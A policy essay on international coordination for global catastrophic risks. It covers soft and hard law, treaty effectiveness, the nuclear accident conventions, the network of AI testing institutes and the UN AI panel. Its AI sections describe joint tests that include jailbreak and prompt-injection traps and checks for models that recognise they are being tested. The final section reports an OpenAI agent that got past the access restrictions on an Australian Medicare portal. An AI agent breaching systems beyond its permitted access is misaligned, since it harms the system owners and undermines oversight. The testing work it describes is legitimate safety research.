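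Some governments worried that the platform would duplicate existing agencies, intrude on their sovereignty or let the Secretary-General decide what counted as an emergency. When UN member states adopted the *Pact for the Future* in September 2024, they agreed that "complex global shocks" needed a better coordinated response and recognised the UN's central role in it. But they left out the standing authority and instead asked Guterres to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing powers and in consultation with them. They also specified that an armed conflict is not in itself such a shock, although its wider effects might lead to one. A secretary-general can therefore still invite governments to a meeting after a nuclear war or a super-eruption, but has no agreed trigger for doing so and no commitments of food or fuel to draw on.

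## When is advice enough, and when are legal duties needed?

A vaccine manufacturer benefits from following WHO's advice on flu strains, but when a government follows WHO's advice to keep borders open, it mainly helps other countries. Scholars of international cooperation have tried to work out when advice that mainly helps others needs to be backed by a legal duty.

### What scholars say about advice and law

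In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why states might want "hard" or "soft" law. Hard law combines a binding obligation, precise wording and an outside body, such as a court, with authority to interpret and apply the rules. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Even a treaty can therefore be fairly soft, like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

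Hard law makes promises more believable, because a state that breaks one may damage its reputation for keeping others. But it can take years to negotiate, and it limits what governments can do in situations they did not foresee. Soft law is easier to agree and revise, and helps states with different interests compromise. Abbott and Snidal therefore reject the idea that soft law is only a failed attempt at hard law.

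Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that penalties can leave states worse off as a group. If a state breaks a treaty and other governments stop trusting it, its victims do not gain as much as it loses. States that expect some violations anyway may prefer a promise with a smaller penalty for breaking it.

Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that regulators, judges and legislators increasingly deal directly with their foreign counterparts, without waiting for diplomats to write a treaty. Kal Raustiala (2002) found that networks of such officials often support treaties, for example by training the people who must carry them out. He also noted that rules tend to spread from powerful regulators, especially American ones, to weaker ones.

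Pierre-Hugues Verdier studied networks of banking, securities and competition regulators, and argued in 2009 that these officials still answer to governments and voters at home. The networks were good at comparing methods, but struggled when an agreement would burden some members much more than others or when a member could gain by cheating. The long delays over the Basel bank standards since then support his argument.

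Global public goods benefit countries whether or not they helped to provide them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes these goods by whose effort they require. One capable state might deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. Slowing climate change depends on all countries' combined emission cuts. Advice that is enough to get an asteroid deflected may therefore be far too weak to get emissions cut.

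### Three problems for four states

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each of four neighbouring states can pay 1 to staff a disease alert system at night. The system gives each state a benefit of 4, but only if all four take part. If they do, each is better off by 3. If one stays out, the other three each lose 1.

No state gains by cheating here, but none wants to pay if another will stay out. A state should pay if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that all three of the others will, because a 25% chance of receiving 4 is worth the 1 it costs. If it judges the others separately, it must be about 63% confident in each. An advisory network can create this confidence by publishing drill results. Enough confidence is harder to create in a larger group, since with twenty states each would have to be about 93% confident in every other.

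The example assumes every state can afford to prepare and would benefit equally. Guinea had no laboratory that could identify Ebola, so it needed equipment more than information about its neighbours' plans.

Restraint is a harder problem. Suppose that each of four states can give up a dangerous kind of experiment. A state that does so loses 3 units of benefit but makes every state, including itself, safer by 1 unit. If all four stop, each gains 4 and loses 3, so it is better off by 1. But whatever the others do, a state that stops loses 3 and gains only 1 from its own decision, so it does better by 2 if it carries on. All four therefore carry on and gain nothing, even if an expert body has convinced them that the experiments are dangerous.

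A penalty above 2 would make a state better off stopping with the others than carrying on alone. With a penalty of 2.5, for example, it would get 0.5 by carrying on alone and 1 by stopping. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

The others could also punish a violator by resuming their own experiments. The violator gains 2 in the first year and then loses 1 in each year that the others continue, so they would have to continue for at least three years to leave it worse off. Each of them would also lose 1 a year. The example leaves out why they would accept that loss, and whether they would dare to punish a great power that could retaliate. It also leaves out governments that keep promises because their own courts or voters expect it.

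Now suppose only one of the four states can deflect an approaching asteroid. The mission would cost it 10 and save it 12, so it would act in its own interest and the others would benefit for free. It would still need good information, because the mission is worth its cost only if the chance of an impact is above about 83%. The others could help by sharing observations, and no legal duty would be needed.

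If the asteroid would instead do only 8 in damage to the capable state, that state would launch only if the others together paid it more than 2, and they would have to bargain over the shares. If two states had suitable rockets, each might wait for the other. The example also leaves out harm from the mission itself, such as a partial deflection that moves the impact to another country. Similarly, a single state might be able to cool the planet with reflective particles against everyone else's wishes, and the others would then want rules to stop it.

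| | Preparing together | Restraint | A single capable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a state that acts | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Benefit | 4 to each state, but only if all four act | 1 to every state for each one that acts | 12 to the state that acts |
| Its net gain from acting | 3 if all the others act, otherwise a loss of 1 | A loss of 2, whatever the others do | 2 |
| What might change its choice | Evidence that the others will act | A penalty above 2 | Evidence that the threat is real |

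Real problems often combine these features. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that companies in every country that sell made-to-order DNA should have to screen orders for dangerous sequences, because a customer whom one company refuses can turn to an unregulated supplier abroad. As in the disease alert example, protection depends on every country. But screening costs money, and a country that doesn't require it may attract business from those that do, so countries also have a reason to cheat. The article therefore favors a legal duty, although it says governments would probably find it hard to agree on one now.

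### Why good compliance can be misleading

States keep most of their treaty promises, usually without enforcement. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded that enforcement matters little. They argue that most violations happen because the wording is vague, states lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. On this view, the best remedies are clearer procedures, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing.

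*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) objects that states choose which promises to make, so they may have a good compliance record because they sign easy treaties. It gives the example of a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district play as accurately as others despite far fewer rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. The paper therefore measures a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

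In their model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff. As they agree on larger cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A cut of 5% is stable if each country would respond to cheating by suspending the treaty for two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension can support a cut of only about 37%, assuming an interest rate of 5%.

They then looked for deep treaties with weak enforcement and found few. The interim US–Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. World trade rules, by contrast, became stricter and easier to enforce at the same time. Some violations were also deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and technical assistance would hardly have prevented that.

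The weak point in this argument is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic could explain away almost any success. Downs and colleagues, for example, concede that three treaties from around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in weapons without strong enforcement, but suggest that the Soviet collapse made those cuts easier than they look.

Their account of the Montreal Protocol is out of date. They cite Barrett's 1994 judgement that the treaty may have achieved little more than countries would have done anyway, and note that most of the early cuts came before ratification. But later amendments turned the original target of halving the main chemicals into a complete phase-out, and Barrett later gave much of the credit to the treaty's trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries.

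Advisory networks can also look successful because they ask for little. For example, when SMPAG's members carry out missions they were already preparing, that is little evidence that its recommendations influence them.

### Stricter terms or more members?

Stricter terms may drive away the states that matter most. Suppose four states each create 25 units of some risk. If all four accept a 10% cut, the total falls by 10 units. If only three accept a 40% cut, it falls by 30, so the stricter agreement cuts the risk by three times as much even though one state stays out.

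Now suppose that one state creates 85 units and the other three create 5 each. The mild agreement still removes 10 units if everyone joins. If the large state rejects the stricter agreement, the others can remove only 6 units between them.

| Who creates the risk | All four accept a 10% cut | Three accept a 40% cut and one stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Each state creates 25 units | 10 units removed | 30 units removed |
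| One creates 85 and stays out of the stricter agreement; the others create 5 each | 10 units removed | 6 units removed |

If the large state alone accepted the 40% cut, it would remove 34 units, more than any of these agreements would. Negotiators should therefore focus more on which states join than on how many. The example may even overstate the stricter agreement's benefit, because the dangerous activity could move to the state outside it. But a small group with strict rules could show that they are affordable and attract new members later.

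In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

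A treaty can also put countries that stay out at a disadvantage, as the Montreal Protocol does by restricting trade with non-members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar rule for AI, under which countries without a certified system for regulating the most advanced AI could not import the best chips. The rule would put strong pressure on importers, but much less on a country that can make good enough chips itself.

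### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The broadest statistical evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Their analysis covered 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

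The outcomes included trade, health, child labour, migration and respect for human rights. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the team found no significant overall benefit. Some results were the opposite of those intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour.

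*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency, which are the main tools of many advisory networks, showed no such association. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to do better. Effects were also larger when measured from signing than from later legal stages, which suggests that the negotiations themselves may change what governments do.

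Trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, possibly because members can retaliate by withdrawing benefits from one another. As *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out, human rights treaties lack this reciprocity. A government that mistreats its own citizens takes no benefit away from other governments, so they have no equivalent benefit to withdraw in return.

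The team's 2016 protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that before it had results, the team had planned to compare policy areas and kinds of enforcement. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked out a chance pattern. But it does not solve the problem that Downs and his co-authors identified. States might accept penalties only when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

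Scholars debated this selection problem long before the review. Jana von Stein suggested that treaties' apparent effects might only reflect which states chose to join. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still change their behaviour. Almost every country has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have few non-members to compare with its members.

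Measurement is also difficult. Christopher Fariss, in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), argued that human rights monitors have become stricter over time, so a country can improve while its reported record stays the same. When he corrected for this, ratifying human rights treaties was associated with better treatment of citizens. Hoffman's team also converted the studies' results into a common statistic that measures how clearly each study detected an effect, which may still be small. Trade economists have abundant data, which makes real effects easier to detect.

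Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This conclusion seems too strong for catastrophic risks. A duty to give early warning might save many lives in an accident too rare to appear in the statistics.

The review also compared treaties with one another rather than with advice, so it gives no reason to think that voluntary arrangements work better. WHO's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad appears to have had little effect. For *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, researchers interviewed people in four high-income countries four years after WHO adopted the code, and most had seen no significant change in policy or regulation as a result.

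### A duty to warn and a choice to help

Two nuclear conventions combine a legal duty with voluntary help. On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet Union admitted the accident at Chernobyl that evening, two days after the explosion. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents and providing assistance. Governments used these guidelines as a basis for the two conventions, which they adopted that September.

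The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident may affect. The state must do so at once, giving the time, place and nature of the accident, and must send further information as the situation develops. Each member also names a contact point that can receive warnings at any hour.

The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened makes this judgement first. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and members can opt out of its procedures for taking disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

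In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. Scientists later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so it isn't clear that anyone broke the convention. Governments have a practical reason to report a large accident, because radiation monitors make one very hard to hide, but monitoring can't force a government to explain what happened.

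The second treaty, on assistance, lets any member ask the others or the IAEA for help. A state that receives a request may refuse, but it must decide promptly and say whether it can help, how much and on what terms. Members must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available.

The country that asked for help directs the work on its territory and may have to repay the costs. It normally protects the helpers from legal claims, except those arising from wilful misconduct by individuals. But a state can opt out of the articles on immunity and compensation when it joins, so the IAEA and potential helpers need to check which terms apply before a team leaves.

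The IAEA puts the assistance convention into practice through its Response and Assistance Network (RANET). Governments register what they could offer, such as teams that search for lost radioactive sources, laboratories that measure contamination, or hospitals that treat radiation injuries. Some would travel to the accident, while others would analyse samples or give advice from home.

When a country asks for help, the IAEA's emergency centre works out what is needed and contacts registered states that might provide it. The country, the IAEA and the helping states then agree on a plan for the tasks, transport, safety and costs. States register what they could offer, but they can decline any request. Many requests have concerned small accidents, such as a worker's overexposure to radiation, so the network has less experience of finding help for a whole region.

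This division between a duty to report and voluntary help makes sense. Reporting an accident is a small burden compared with the harm that silence could do to neighbours. Sending a team is a larger one, and a government may need its own experts if fallout is heading its way. A legal duty to help would either have so many exceptions that it meant little or oblige states to send people they could not spare. But without one, a poor country has no guarantee that anyone will come. A few richer members could reduce this risk by promising to keep a small number of teams on standby.

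The duty to notify also gave the IAEA no independent way to find out what was happening. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA depended heavily on information from Japan, and other governments wanted to know what might happen next. That September, IAEA members agreed that the agency should analyse the available information in a nuclear emergency and publish its own assessment of the likely scenarios.

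### Other ways to combine advice and law

A government can have a legal duty to respond to advice without having to follow it. The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created after the 2008 financial crisis, warns governments and regulators about dangers to the whole financial system. It can't give them orders, but they must report how they acted on its recommendations or justify doing nothing. If the board finds the explanation inadequate, it tells the Council, where EU governments meet. Governments have a similar duty to give WHO their reasons for travel restrictions, but it has worked poorly because many ignored it.

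Automatic review makes it harder for a government to avoid scrutiny. Under the old world trade rules, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have adopted a ruling unless everyone, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the system also needs judges, and the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases. A losing state can now stall by filing an appeal. For health preparedness, *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that both WHO's external evaluations and its newer peer review are voluntary, so a government with serious weaknesses can decline to take part.

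Governments can also try out a rule before they make it law. In 1989 two UN bodies began running a voluntary scheme that let countries say whether they would accept imports of certain banned or severely restricted chemicals. States turned the scheme into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, after officials had nearly a decade of experience with it. Governments can also start with general duties and leave room for more detailed agreements, as they did in WHO's tobacco convention. Its members adopted an agreement on illicit trade in 2012, and it took effect in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

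But experts may behave differently once they know their advice could become law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) warn in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* that binding and voluntary rules can undermine each other when powerful states disagree. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, had written voluntary food standards for decades when new world trade rules made them important in legal disputes. In July 1995, six months after those rules took effect, its members voted 33 to 29 to approve limits for growth hormones in beef. The United States wanted the limits, and the European Union, which banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, opposed them. The EU kept its ban, and the United States soon challenged it at the WTO.

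## What does the network of AI institutes do?

The AI network recommends ways to test AI models but sets no limits on what the models may do. This has so far kept it out of a dispute like the one over beef hormones. Most of its members are AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks. The members run tests together, compare methods and write advice for other organisations that test models.

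### Ten members

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed on a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on preventing fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

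The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy supported the Seoul statement, but only the EU represents them in the network. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs.

China and India are the most important countries outside the network. Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models, and India is one of the largest markets for AI. Both have bodies that could plausibly take part. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, and Chinese research institutions launched an association for AI safety and development the following month. Anyone can use the methods the network publishes, but neither government helps write them.

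Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed the network's present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The role is mainly organisational. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain promised to lead the work of turning members' discussions into detailed guidance during 2026. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed the first guidance document, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

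### Three joint tests

In a joint test, the institutes first choose a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. They translate it if necessary, and one or more institutes run the models on it. Members then check the answers in languages their staff speak and try to explain any differences.

| Published | Institutes that ran models | Models | Tasks | Main result | Lesson about comparability |
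|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and general questions in 14 languages | Reading scores for the same model differed by up to 9.4 points | Agree on the set-up first and record every setting |
| February 2025 | Singapore, UK, Australia, Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English | A translated question may not be the same test |
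| July 2025 | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia, France, South Korea | Models the report does not name | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | The better of the two main agents passed fewer than half of the fraud and leak tasks | Repeat each task, because results vary between attempts |

Developers have long since overtaken these models, so the scores are history. The lessons about method have lasted better.

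### How one model got three scores

The network's first test showed that testers can easily get different results from the same model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 on the same benchmark of school maths problems. Each institute included eight solved examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the final American and British scores were 96.4% and 94.8%.

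The institutes exchanged their code and read one another's transcripts. They traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. For example, if a limit cuts off an answer before its conclusion, the software can mark it wrong even though the reasoning was sound. After the institutes aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so about six in ten of the mistakes it first recorded were due to the test rather than the model.

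On a reading benchmark, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute gave no examples but had the model reason step by step and spent longer refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7.

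None of these reading scores is wrong, but Britain's is closer to what a casual user would get and the American one to the best the model could do. A government worried about dangerous abilities needs to know the model's best, because an attacker will also try more than one prompt.

### Ten languages and one copyright problem

Singapore led the language tests in the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English, and the models did worst on jailbreaks.

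A third AI model also marked the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one case, the user had a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model approved the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

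Canada's institute found a subtler problem that better translation could not have fixed. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping a Canadian user would not have been wrong.

The institutes also tested whether Mistral Large's hacking ability changed when the prompts were in Japanese or Korean. This time they agreed on all the prompting methods beforehand, so they needed much less checking than in the first exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

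### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The network published it to accompany its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. Some were requests to commit fraud. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real data or money was at risk.

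One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures don't measure safety alone, because on some harmless tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't use its tools properly. In English, this problem occurred in about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks. A later model could therefore score higher simply because it was more competent.

The two AI judges were also less reliable than in the language exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) later ran their own test on data leaks, because the network's exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

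Britain led the hacking tests. British, Australian and EU testers gave two other models 119 tasks from two benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting did. Doubling one model's text allowance made almost no difference, even though the model had used up its original allowance on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed.

Each model tried every task ten times. On the easier benchmark, about half of the tasks had a mix of successes and failures across attempts. This is a reason for caution about the fraud and data leak results, whose main figures came from a single attempt at each task.

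### Who gets to run the models?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the records of all three exercises to see what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada took part in the second and third exercises, but there is no record of either running a model.

Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network and Kenya had no control over the judges, so the people best placed to notice these errors had little power to correct them.

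The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada can afford to run models, so money cannot fully explain its smaller role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. This would slow the exercises, but more countries would learn to test a model without waiting for Singapore or Britain.

### What the 2026 guidance covers

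*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice on automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. The advice follows the order in which a tester would work.

Testers should decide why they are running a test and exactly what it should measure, and state what it leaves out. For example, "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is precise enough to test, but "intelligence" is not.

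**Choosing benchmarks.** People choosing a benchmark should read some of its questions, check that the difficulty is suitable and look for human scores to compare with. If every leading model scores close to 100%, the results no longer show which is better. The maths benchmark in the network's first test probably had this problem, as members admitted at the time. Scores can also be too high if the questions were in a model's training data.

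**Eliciting capability.** A model may be able to do more than its first answers suggest, so testers try different prompts and settings to find out. They should not do this on the questions used for the final score, because they may choose a prompt that works well on those questions and few others. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for refining the method and the remaining 20–30% for the final test.

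These proportions can leave too few questions for the final test if a benchmark is small. Out of 200 questions, only about 47 might remain. A model that answers 80% of such questions correctly could then easily score from 69% to 91% by chance. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of questions matters more.

Testers should record the model's version, the company that hosted it, its settings for randomness and reasoning effort, and whether its safeguards were on. They should run each question several times, keep full transcripts as well as average scores, and check a sample of the automated marks against human judgements. They also need to look for cheating, such as finding the answers online, and for signs that the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

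The guidance explicitly leaves out how to interpret results, apart from advising testers to report how uncertain their scores are. Under broad principles that members had agreed in February 2026, testers should report each evaluation separately, justify any claim about the real world and make their main findings clear to non-specialists. But a minister could not use any of this to judge whether a score of 80% on a set of biology questions is a reason to delay a model's release.

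The guidance also leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. These are probably the most important tests for catastrophic risk. The network reasonably began with automated benchmarks because new testers will probably run those first, and members plan to concentrate on agents next. Canada's institute has recommended publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

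### Two readings of the new name

The network's members may be retreating from safety. Britain's institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, and that June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats both changes as part of a wider shift towards national security. The US institute did not take part in the network's third test. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* that CAISI participated to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's guidance presents testing mainly as a way to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence.

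The other reading is that members chose work they could all support. The network had focused on measurement from the start. Its first test used school maths and reading, and members said at the time that they were studying methods rather than seeking new findings about safety. The new name also suited an American government that had become hostile to talk of AI safety. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft guidance on benchmarks became a starting point for the network's own. If the United States had left, the network would have lost the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

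The second reading fits the technical work better, because much of that work would be the same under either name. But members seem to have limited their work in order to agree. Adan and colleagues found no joint test by the network after July 2025, and the guidance that followed covers some of its least contentious work. New joint tests of agents and safeguards would show more clearly than another change of name that members still want to deal with dangerous systems.

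### Who can make a developer cooperate?

The network can help its members test AI models in the same way, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model or make a government act on the results. Its influence therefore depends on what each member can do in its own jurisdiction. The network has also not published criteria for when to warn governments about a dangerous model.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which belongs to the network, does this work. These powers took effect in August 2026. They mainly concern models on the EU market, so they do not guarantee testing before release.

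Britain's institute gets early access to AI models through voluntary agreements. CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have agreed to share models before release. The American institute began with similar arrangements, signing non-binding memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

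Early access can be valuable even without legal powers. CEPA reports that the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. In 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

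Members' budgets differ as much as their powers. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, Canada promised C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. These sums cover different periods, but *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, calls the British institute the best-funded agency of its kind. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing power for tests.

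### Britain loses access and gets it back

Events in Britain in September 2026 showed that voluntary access to models can be fragile. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. In a letter published that month, the institute explained that Anthropic was letting only organisations in the United States use Mythos 5.1, one of its newest models.

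On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its decision. Reuters repeated the report but had not yet received answers to its questions from the US president's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. In a government-published speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said that Britain had worked for weeks with the US government and the developers to "retain access". When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express'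 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Britain and the US both belong to the network, but Narayan credited the result to direct talks with the US government and the companies. The companies had no legal duty to give Britain their models, so a request from Washington was enough to put Britain's access in doubt. A British law requiring tests before release would give the companies a reason to resist such a request, but they could also respond to the law by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere.

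Britain has also looked for partners that depend less on Washington. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries could share staff and methods, but they would still need American companies' permission to test most of the leading models before release.

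### The UN's panel of individual experts

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel includes experts from the United States and China.

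The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It presents the report to a UN meeting on AI governance that is open to every member state. The report should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, so the panel has no more authority over developers than the network has.

Members of the UN panel serve as individual experts, so they can support conclusions that their governments dislike, while the head of a national institute may have to consider what a minister will think. The panel also has a stronger claim to speak to countries outside the network, since all UN member states could vote on its appointment. But its members cannot promise a laboratory's time or a government's data, whereas an institute with staff, computers and an agreement with a developer can test a new model within days.

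The panel could judge what test results mean for the world as a whole, which would help with the interpretation that the network's guidance leaves out. It would need good results to do this, but the network's joint tests used models that were already public or that the network did not name. For evidence about the newest systems, the panel would have to rely on what individual institutes and developers choose to publish.

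## Who would warn and coordinate in an AI emergency?

Developers usually decide when a government learns that one of their AI systems has done something it shouldn't have. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website, and OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. The incident did little damage, but the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November show how slowly a warning can be passed on.

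### An 83-day warning

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. After failing to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, it got past the restrictions on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

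| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
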